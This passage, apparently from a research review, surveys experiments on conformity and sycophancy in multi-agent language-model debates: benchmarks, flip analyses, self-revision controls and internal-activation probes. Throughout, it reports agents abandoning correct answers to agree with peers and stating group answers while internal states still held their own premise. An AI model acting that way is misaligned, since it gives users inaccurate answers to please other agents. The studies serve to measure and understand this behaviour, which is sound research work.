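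*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also respond to normative influence, using a question with no right answer. A model had to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave it a private preference for one fruit and reported that other members preferred the other. With four such members, four of the six models followed them more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Informational influence can't explain this difference, because naming the ballot gives no information about which fruit is better. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but it followed the others much more when the vote would count in a later evaluation. Five models also responded to informational influence, following the others more when the prompt said that they had seen the room. Only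 Llama-3.1-8B reacted to none of these changes.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the other members in such a test are only lines of text. They can't respond or do anything that matters to the model, so its behaviour probably reflects patterns from human writing rather than actual group pressure. The objection is fair, but it also partly applies to most debates, where agents respond to one another but usually can't reward agreement or punish dissent.

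Newer models still conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and recent Gemini families. Each model filled the blank in a sentence a hundred times to show which words it favoured. It then chose between two words (and two fillers), first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

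When that word was one the model itself often wrote, its share of the choices rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. The increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words with a very different meaning, the share barely rose. This matters for debates between copies of one model, because the wrong answers the copies see are ones the model is likely to give itself. But each trial was a new conversation with a single exposure, so the experiment can't show the effect of repeated rounds.

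### Scripted groups with a history

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark that varies how long a model has interacted with a group. It presents each of its 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language under five protocols.

In the Raw protocol, the model answers alone. Under Correct Guidance and Wrong Guidance, it first reads the answers of six scripted agents, who are all right or all wrong, respectively. The Trust and Doubt protocols add earlier discussions of other questions, five by default. Under Trust, the scripted agents answered those earlier questions correctly but get the current one wrong, and Doubt reverses this. The model never learns which answers were correct.

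For the three protocols that could mislead a model, the conformity rate is the share of the questions it answers correctly alone that it gets wrong under the protocol:

$$CR_P = \frac{|\text{right under Raw and wrong under } P|}{|\text{right under Raw}|}.$$

| Model | Wrong Guidance (%) | Trust (%) | Doubt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
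| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

The name "conformity rate" is misleading for the Doubt protocol. All six agents give the right answer there, so a model that answers wrongly has disagreed with the group, which is the opposite of conforming. Llama3.1-8B did this on 91.2% of the questions it could answer correctly alone. Only the Wrong Guidance and Trust columns give direct evidence of whether models copy mistakes.

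Conformity rates also include some answers that models would have changed without any peer pressure, and part of the effect may come from the repeated text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that small open models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers after reading a wrong answer repeated without any speaker, compared with 10.3% when only asked to check again.

Having more earlier discussions made Llama3-70B more likely to follow the group into a mistake. Its rate of doing so was 14.7% with no earlier discussion (the Wrong Guidance condition). Under Trust, which is the same situation with earlier discussions added, the rate was 33.9% after one discussion and 44.4% after five. The first discussion therefore added about 19 points, and the next four added about 10 in total. Qwen2-72B's rate hardly changed, rising from 28.9% with no earlier discussion to 30.5%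 after five.

Weng and colleagues also report an independence rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly alone and still answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt. As the number of earlier discussions rose from one to five, this rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6% for Llama3-70B and from 61.1% to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B. The number of agents who agreed with one another had a larger effect than the number of earlier discussions.

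These earlier discussions concern other questions and are not rounds of a debate, so the experiment measures how a group's record affects trust in the group.

Asking models to double-check their answers didn't reliably reduce conformity either. When Weng and colleagues tried it, Llama3-70B's conformity rate under the Trust protocol fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. On reflection, Qwen2-72B often discarded its own answer and joined the majority.

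### Which flips happen in later rounds

Wynn and colleagues looked for conformity in actual debates by classifying every answer change their GPT, Llama and Mistral agents made. Most agents that started with a wrong answer still had a wrong one afterwards. Switches from right to wrong outnumbered those from wrong to right, though groups that start out mostly right would show some of this imbalance even without conformity.

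In round 2, harmful flips again outnumbered helpful ones, and agents that had kept their correct answers in round 1 were less able to do so. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to growing social pressure. This result is the most direct evidence that conformity increases with length, but the study compares only two rounds. It also has no self-revision control, so some of the later flips could be agents reconsidering on their own.

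An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely the more support it had. This is consistent with social pressure, but also with the calculation above, in which an isolated agent should switch. A correct agent is also more likely to be alone on a hard question, where its answer may be less stable to begin with. The effect varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, the GPT and Mistral agents made far fewer harmful flips than the Llama agents, although GPT was the strongest of the three models and Mistral the weakest.

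Wynn and colleagues then tried to make agreement less attractive by telling each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from a finding in political science that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for being right. Harmful flips did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases became more common.

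This prompt might have helped if the agents had been giving up answers they knew to be right in order to agree. It did not help, which fits better with agents that mistake the others' answers for good evidence. But the test is weak, because the payoff was only a sentence in the prompt, with no training or actual reward to back it.

#### Sycophancy between agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, blame sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with whoever the model is addressing at the expense of accuracy. Most earlier work had studied sycophancy between a model and its user. Yao and colleagues extend the definition to debates, where they call an agent sycophantic if it agrees excessively with another agent, putting harmony ahead of its own task. For a debater, this typically means dropping a correct answer to match a wrong one.

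They ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and on CommonsenseQA. Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the agents disagreed at round 0 and at least one was right. It is the share of these questions on which the agents did not all end with the right answer.

| Agents | MMLU-Pro, best single agent (%) | Debate (%) | Collapse rate (%) | CommonsenseQA, best single agent (%) | Debate (%) | Collapse rate (%) |
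|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 49.4 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 51.6 |

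The collapse rates overstate the harm because they include debates that ended in disagreement, even if one agent held on to the right answer throughout. Debate beat the best single agent in seven of the fourteen comparisons, including all four that used three agents on MMLU-Pro. According to the paper's summary, sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single agent, but this is mainly true of debates between two agents. None of these figures compares debate with plain voting.

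To connect the failures with sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher scores abandoned correct positions more often, with a correlation of 0.902. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match the others. An agent that drops a correct answer for a peer's wrong one is therefore likely to score high on both measures.

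A better test varied the agents' instructions across eight levels, from putting accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing to pleasing the other agents even if that made the answer less accurate. Across all combinations of these levels, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, and they scored lowest when both were told to be agreeable. For one Llama and one Qwen agent on MMLU-Pro, the best and worst combinations were 5.9 points apart. Chance probably accounts for part of this gap, since these are the extremes of many trials. Agreeableness does seem to reduce accuracy, but even explicit instructions to please had only a moderate effect.

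Yao and colleagues also tracked sycophancy across rounds on CommonsenseQA. It was typically lowest in the first round and then increased, as agents became less willing to defend correct positions, and they recommend stopping after two or three exchanges. Wynn and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that disagreement falls as a debate proceeds and that this fall is associated with lower accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents followed the majority more as debates went on.

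It's hard to know how much of this increase comes from a change in the agents, because the sycophancy score covers only questions on which agents still disagree, and this set shrinks with every round. The remaining questions may be harder, which would make agents easier to sway. On the other hand, easily swayed agents should settle their disagreements early, leaving those that are harder to sway. Scoring each agent at every round on a fixed set of questions would help separate these effects.

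### Speaking at once or in turn

Conformity also depends on whether an agent has already committed to an answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models blamed the writer, the other people, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. They answered either simultaneously or in turn, for up to three rounds after the opening answers.

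When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini. In debates with GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict 28.2% of the time and Gemini 41.2%.

When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. If Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases, compared with only 40% in the opposite order. When both gave their opening verdicts independently, they agreed on 66.1% of the dilemmas. So GPT-4.1 moved towards Claude's verdict, whereas Claude seems to have moved away from GPT-4.1's.

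Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these influences. For model $m$, dilemma $d$ and round $r$, the score of a verdict $v$ is

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n^{\text{prev}}_{vd,r} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n^{\text{within}}_{vd,r}.$$

The terms $\theta$ and $\phi$ capture the model's general preferences and the features of the dilemma. The term with $\alpha$ applies if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The two counts $n$ are how often others gave the verdict in previous rounds and earlier in the current round. A higher score makes a verdict more likely. The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of choosing the verdict change.

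| Influence on the choice of a verdict (odds ratio) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this verdict in the previous round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Another agent gave it in a previous round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Another agent gave it earlier in this round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, one earlier speaker choosing it in the same round raises that to about 70%. The model's own previous verdict has a similar effect, which explains how the same model can be both stubborn and conformist. An agent that speaks second in the opening round has no previous verdict of its own to offset the first speaker's influence.

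The middle row of the table is relevant to longer debates. The odds that Claude chose a verdict rose by 47% for each time another agent had given it in a previous round, so three repetitions would roughly triple them ($1.47^3 \approx 3.2$). The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1 and absent for Gemini. But the fitted model gives every repetition the same weight, so it doesn't test whether an agent becomes easier to persuade over time. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, the results also can't show whether any changes of verdict were mistakes.

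### Have the agents that give in changed their minds?

A person who goes along with a group may still privately disagree. If agents do the same, their final answers could leave out information that a vote would have used.

The simplest way to find out is to ask an agent again after the discussion. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss international relations in groups of five. Each agent gave its opinion privately before and after the discussion. Some voiced the group's view during the discussion but then returned to their original opinion, much like people who conform only in public.

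Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers that other agents appeared to have influenced. Llama3-70B's replies acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and in 151 they stated that the model would now choose differently. Qwen2-72B's replies acknowledged it in only 7 of 260 cases and kept the original answer in 228. These replies don't establish that Llama merely went along with the other agents while Qwen was persuaded. Asking a model why it chose an answer can suggest that the answer was wrong, and its explanation may not match what produced the choice.

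#### Looking for the original premise

*Silent Dissent* avoids this problem by examining a model's internal states. It uses two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", the model first has to identify the country as Spain. The experiment looks in those states for Spain, which never appears in the conversation.

The agent first answers alone, and only the questions it gets right are kept. Scripted agents then all state a wrong answer taken from another fact, such as "Rome". As the agent begins its second answer, the researchers examine the activations (the numbers passed from one layer of the network to the next) in layers chosen before the test. A technique called the Jacobian lens turns these numbers into a ranking of the words and word fragments the model is ready to produce.

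"Spain" counts as a hit if it is among the top 100 out of more than 128,000. The score is the hit rate for the original premise minus the hit rate for an unrelated country or city, so 0 means no detectable trace. The table shows the results with three scripted agents. In the "hidden" condition, the researchers removed the agent's own first answer from the conversation.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Trace of original premise, visible | Trace of original premise, hidden |
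|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The trace scores are for agents that gave in. Many of them still had the original premise in their internal states while stating the group's answer. The premise was also detectable when the first answer was hidden, so the models must have been able to work it out again from the question.

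The agents also showed traces of the premise behind the wrong answer, such as Italy, so traces of the original premise don't mean that they still believed their first answer. In two models, the original premise could still affect what the agent said. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Gemma and Llama showed no such effect. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results.

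A missing trace is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the trace nearly vanished in three of the four models. This may be because an agent that only has to repeat an answer doesn't work out its own.

The large effect of hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer is consistent with the moral-dilemma debates, where GPT-4.1 kept to a verdict it had already given. It also shows how much a conformity rate depends on the test. Llama-3.1-8B conformed on 90% of questions in this test, but its rate under Wrong Guidance in BenchForm was 35.3%, and the other members did not influence it in the vote about fruit.

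Only Qwen3.5-4B went through longer scripted debates. When every round appeared in full, its agents began replying with words such as "correct" or "identical" by round 3, so the researchers replaced earlier rounds with one-line summaries. Among the 49 agents that gave in at every round, the trace of the original premise fell from 0.86 in round 1 to 0.54 in round 3. The fall is consistent with gradual persuasion, but a substantial trace remained after three rounds of unanimous opposition.

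#### A collapse without conformity

*Silent Dissent* also includes debates without scripted agents, in which three copies of each model debated up to 400 facts for three rounds. The result for Qwen3.6-27B doesn't fit the conformity explanation at all. The group's most common answer was right 78% of the time in round 1, 30% in round 2 and 44% in round 3.

Of 648 agents that were right in round 1, 414 switched to an answer that no other agent had given in that round, and only two adopted another agent's answer. A further check, using a rule fixed in advance, did not show that malformed or empty answers caused the drop in accuracy, and the cause remains unknown.

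Accuracy fell much less when the researchers read answers from the agents' internal activations. A vote based on which candidate answer ranked highest in each agent's activations was still right 66% to 69% of the time in rounds 2 and 3. The activations therefore often still contained information that pointed to the right answer after the agents had stopped stating it. In the other three models, stated answers remained at least as accurate as those read from the activations.

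This result covers one model and one kind of factual question, so it doesn't show that most losses in debates have such a cause. But researchers who recorded only accuracy by round could easily have blamed conformity for a 48-point drop, even though it played almost no part. Baltaji and colleagues also found new answers in the GPT-3.5 discussions, where 15.6% of the private opinions given after a debate had not come up earlier. To count a flip as conformity, researchers need to know at least that the agent moved to an answer it had read.

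## Is it the other agents, the second look or the extra text?

Even when an agent switches to an answer it has just read, reading it may not have caused the switch. Suppose a model picks option B 60% of the time on some question and option C 40% of the time. Of five copies, three answer B and two answer C. If all five answer again without reading each other's answers, each B agent has a 40% chance of moving to C, the answer two other agents gave. In a debate transcript, that switch would look like conformity. Such coincidences are likely when the agents are copies of one model.

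A debate round gives an agent a second look at the question, a longer prompt, and the other agents' responses. Self-revision provides only the second look. Inserting text about unrelated problems adds length but no information about the question. Comparing debate with these two controls shows roughly how much each factor contributes.

Two experiments from 2026 compared debate with self-revision. With GPT-4o, reading other agents' responses changed many answers, but the group ended up no more accurate than after self-revision. With smaller models, debate often did worse than self-revision. The reasons differ between models and are partly due to the experiment's design.

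### Five GPT-4o agents and one exchange

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five GPT-4o agents. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete records, giving 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. For each pair, the agent did three separate versions of round 1, all starting from the same round 0 answer. One version was self-revision. In the other two, the agent also saw the four other agents' answers, either alone or with their reasoning. All three prompts contained the same request to reconsider the question.

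| | Round 0 | Self-revision | With others' answers | With answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that changed their answer, disputed questions (%) | – | 36.98 | 46.85 | 50.56 |
| Individual accuracy, disputed questions (%) | 36.88 | 42.17 | 44.48 | 45.87 |
| Joint accuracy, all 4,900 questions (%) | 76.22 | 77.35 | 77.18 | 77.35 |

So 37% of the pairs changed with no information from other agents. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed all of the 46.85% to conformity. Of those changes, 55% came from agents that also changed under self-revision, though not always to the same answer.

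Hao and colleagues therefore counted conformity only among the 3,277 pairs that had kept their answer under self-revision. Of these, 960 (29.3%) switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the answers. That is good evidence of peer influence, but the true rate is probably somewhat lower, because each agent revised alone only once and could have kept its answer in one call and dropped it in the next by chance. GPT-4o isn't fully consistent even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. When the researchers asked it the same 198 GPQA-Diamond questions three times, two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time.

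The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers to these questions when it was shown its earlier answer and asked to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to "reconsider". Debate prompts usually invite the model to update its answer, so some of the changes in any debate come from that wording.

#### Where the changes led

Peer influence did not mostly make answers worse. The table divides the changes by the least information that was enough to produce them.

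| What preceded the change | Changes | Harmful | Helpful | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Others' answers, after a stable self-revision | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Others' reasoning, after resisting both of the above | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the 960 switches that count as conformity, 31% were harmful, 36% were helpful and 33% replaced one wrong answer with another. Helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by a small margin, about two standard errors. Agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning made slightly more harmful switches than helpful ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

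An agent can correct a mistake by following others only if one of them has the right answer. Of the 1,811 pairs in which the agent was wrong and kept its answer under self-revision, 49% had no correct agent to follow, and only 11% had a majority for the right answer. When the right answer was available, GPT-4o was somewhat selective. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose own answers had equal support in the group and found that wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33.1% of the time, while correct agents switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time.

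In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled the four other answers by writing them themselves. They used 250 questions on which an agent was wrong and had kept its answer under self-revision.

| Correct answers among the four others | Agents that then answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 89.2 |

When only one of the four answers was correct, the other three all gave the same wrong answer, and few agents switched to the correct one. The jump to 61.2% came with a second correct answer, which also broke up the wrong majority. The agents saw no reasoning in this test, so they could only weigh the answers against their own view of the question. Since every agent started out wrong, the test measures how well a group can correct a member, but not how easily the same group could mislead one.

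#### What the group gained

Plain voting got 76.22% of all questions right, and both self-revision and full debate got 77.35%. Compared with plain voting, self-revision corrected 130 group answers and made 75 right ones wrong, a net gain of nearly four standard errors. Full debate produced no net gain over self-revision, with 107 answers corrected and 107 made wrong. Without the self-revision control, debate's 1.1-point gain over plain voting would have been attributed to the exchange of arguments.

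Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose by 3.7 points between self-revision and full debate, which is only about 0.8 points when spread over all 4,900 questions. The 95% interval for the difference in joint accuracy runs from −0.6 to +0.6 points, so a small benefit to the group is still possible.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 23 small models. Agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, yet three agents answering three times each were no more accurate on mathematics or MMLU than a vote among nine independent answers. On CommonsenseQA, the independent vote was 2.3 points more accurate.

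Hao and colleagues studied only one exchange, so their results can't show whether gains and losses would still cancel out in round 2 or round 5. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers. Under self-revision on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see the other agents' answers, so seeing them may make an unstable model less likely to change its own.

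#### Does empty text persuade?

The study also tested whether an argument needs any content. In 500 cases, an agent with an assigned correct answer read one other agent's wrong answer, presented in four ways. One of these used generic text that praised the answer's overall fit and coherence without addressing the question.

| Wrong answer presented with | GPT-4o adopted it (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
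|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o was more likely to follow generic text than a bare claim, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to. All three models followed the plausible argument most often. The arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, but length alone would not explain why DeepSeek followed arguments more often than a bare claim and generic text less often.

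These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and in almost half of them the prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own first answer when the agent had actually answered differently.

### Reasoning about other people's problems

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the effect of the extra text itself. Ten copies of a model answered a question, then revised their answers in rounds 1 and 2. In the unrelated-text control, each agent received reasoning that agents had written about different problems from the same benchmark. They used GSM-Hard and a set they call MMLU-Hard, which combines college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and professional accounting. The table shows accuracy in percent, measured after round 2 for the groups.

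| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Self-revision | Unrelated text | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

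Debate scored below self-revision in every row, but the effect of unrelated text varied widely. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 17 points lower with unrelated text than with self-revision, and another 11 points lower with relevant text from peers. So more than half of the total loss appeared when the added text contained no information about the question. On the same benchmark, Qwen scored 4.4 points higher with unrelated text than with debate, and slightly higher than with self-revision. Extra text alone did not hurt Qwen, so what the other agents wrote about the problem probably did. Llama's three results on GSM-Hard are too close together to separate the causes.

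Unrelated reasoning isn't neutral padding, though. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that solutions to other problems could supply useful arithmetic steps or formatting, which might be why Qwen did well with them. If so, the comparison with debate exaggerates the harm from relevant text.

Another test reduced the amount of text instead. Each Qwen agent read responses from two, four or nine of the other agents. Accuracy was 59.7%, 56.7% and 58.8% on GSM-Hard, and 60.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. If length were the main problem for Qwen, accuracy should have been clearly lower with nine agents' responses than with two.

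#### A majority that disappeared

Conformity doesn't explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard very well. In the last round, 70% of the agents that had been right became wrong. If they had been copying the majority, agreement should have been higher in debate than in self-revision, as it was for Qwen and Llama. But 42.3% of agents held the most common answer in debate, compared with 55.2% in self-revision. This scattering of answers resembles the unexplained collapse of Qwen3.6-27B in *Silent Dissent*, where agents gave up right answers for ones that no agent had proposed.

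Ministral answered 100 GSM-Hard questions in each of three runs, for 300 attempts. In 100 of them, the group answer was right after self-revision but wrong after debate. In 96 of those 100, at least one debating agent had started with the right answer, and in 56, a majority had.

Plain voting was right in 83 of the 300 attempts (27.7%). Debate must have lost at least 56 of those, and since it finished with 62 right, it must also have gained at least 35 that plain voting had missed. At least 91 attempts therefore changed between right and wrong, although the net fall was only seven points. Accuracy had already dropped to 18.3% after the first exchange.

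#### Majority-following by round

Bertalanič and Fortuna report a "modal sycophancy rate", which they describe as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the previous round's most common answer. In round 2 of the GSM-Hard debates, the rate was 73.4% for Qwen, 58.4% for Llama and 26.5% for Ministral. On MMLU-Hard, the rates were 85.5%, 70.2% and 80.5%. They report that the rates rose from round to round. In a smaller additional test of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the rate rose from 93.8% in round 1 to 96.5% in round 2 on GSM-Hard, and from 95.6% to 97.4% on MMLU-Hard.

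These figures greatly overstate conformity. For the reasoning model, they include every agent whose answer matches the most common one, even agents that never changed their answer, and only 2% to 6% of the model's answers changed in each round. The main results appear to use the same count. With unrelated text at the longer answer limit, the rate on the four-option questions was 24% to 25%, about the rate expected if letters matched by chance. A rising rate therefore shows that agreement grew, which also happens when agents converge on a correct answer.

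#### Oracle accuracy in practice

Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured the gap between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of the vote. They interpret a large gap as a sign that sycophantic groups discard correct answers. But the gap also exists when the agents never read one another, and it is usually larger then.

| After round 2 (%) | Debate: oracle | Debate: vote | Self-revision: oracle | Self-revision: vote |
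|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 64.5 | 58.8 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 53.0 | 20.7 | 67.0 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 48.7 | 39.3 | 54.7 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 74.3 | 60.7 | 87.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 81.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 69.3 | 45.0 | 89.3 | 47.7 |

The gap was larger in debate than in self-revision only for Ministral on GSM-Hard (32 points compared with 19). In the other five cases it was larger in self-revision, because agents that don't converge give a wider range of answers. On multiple-choice questions, many of these are lucky guesses. If ten agents each chose at random among four options, at least one would be right $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$ of the time.

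Oracle accuracy is more informative on GSM-Hard, where a random guess almost never hits the right number. There it was 6 to 14 points lower after debate than after self-revision, so fewer groups contained any correct answer that a better voting rule could have found. (For Qwen the difference may be smaller, since another table in the paper gives 65.7% for self-revision, not 70.3%.)

### How far to trust the comparison

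The paper's case against debate depends on comparing it with self-revision, and debate looks better when compared with plain voting. Qwen's oracle accuracy on GSM-Hard was only 39.7% at round 0. Plain voting can't have done better than that, so debate's 58.8% beat it by at least 19 points. Choi and colleagues found the opposite with the same model on easier mathematics.

The prompts may account for much of this improvement. At round 0, agents were told to be concise and write no more than four lines. The revision prompt asked for brief reasoning but set no line limit, so agents could write more when they revised. The single-agent tests support this explanation. A lone Qwen agent's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% to 43.5% when it was given a larger token allowance and a prompt to work carefully and check its result. Llama's rose from 19.7% to 40.0%, although Ministral's fell to 18.7%.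 On MMLU-Hard, single agents with this prompt scored 66.7% (Qwen), 70.0% (Ministral) and 46.7% (Llama), all higher than ten agents in debate. Debate and self-revision used the same prompts in each round, so the difference between the round 0 and revision prompts doesn't affect the comparison between them.

The limit on answer length could affect accuracy. Agents could write up to 350 tokens on GSM-Hard and 1,024 on MMLU-Hard. The researchers had raised the MMLU-Hard limit after many answers broke off before the final line. Ministral's results on MMLU-Hard show how much the limit mattered.

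| Ministral, accuracy after round 2 (%) | Self-revision | Unrelated text | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard, limit of 350 tokens | 67.0 | 59.7 | 40.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, limit of 1,024 tokens | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| GSM-Hard, limit of 350 tokens | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |

With the short limit, software could not read 82.2% of Ministral's final answers in debate, and raising the limit removed most of the 26-point loss. The GSM-Hard results have the same ordering and a similar gap, but they still come from runs with the short limit.

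Bertalanič and Fortuna report that at most 0.9% of answers on GSM-Hard were unreadable, which counts against the explanation that answers were cut off. However, a cut-off answer could still count as readable if the software found a number in the unfinished calculation. The paper's token counts seem to cover a single round. If so, Ministral's answers averaged about 338 tokens in debate, just short of the limit, compared with 253 in self-revision. These counts are not entirely reliable, because they list the same output for self-revision and unrelated text in all six cases. Still, the study's most dramatic result needs a rerun with a longer limit before it can count as strong evidence that peers or extra text damage reasoning.

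Sample size is another weakness. Qwen answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, but every other row of the main table uses 100 questions repeated three times. The paper calculates its error margins of about 5.6 points as if the repetitions were 300 different questions. For conclusions about new questions, the margin could be closer to ten points. The paper's significance tests also don't always match its counts. For Llama on GSM-Hard, only self-revision was right 20 times and only debate was right 15 times, which gives a p-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.155.

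Some of the smaller differences also change with the temperature or the model. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.4, Qwen's six-point disadvantage in debate on MMLU-Hard became a 1.7-point advantage. With Qwen3-8B, plain voting scored 73.0% on GSM-Hard, debate 72.0% and self-revision 73.6%. On MMLU-Hard, the scores were 86.0%, 90.0% and 87.0%. These tests used 100 questions, so debate's lead over plain voting on MMLU-Hard was four questions.

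The most dependable result is Qwen's on GSM-Hard, where debate ended 2.2 points below self-revision. Even if the three runs count as only one, the gap is a little more than two standard errors. Reading other agents' work on the same problem probably did some harm there, though much less than Ministral's figures suggest.

### Longer debates and newer models

Debate was slightly more accurate than plain voting in a third controlled study. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three rounds of debate with three rounds of self-revision, using groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral judgment and the refusal of harmful requests, and 1,700 have a reference answer. On multiple-choice questions where the software could read every answer, debate beat plain voting by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma.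 Llama's gain of 0.5 points was inconclusive. Only Llama did clearly better with debate than with self-revision, mainly because self-revision had made it less accurate.

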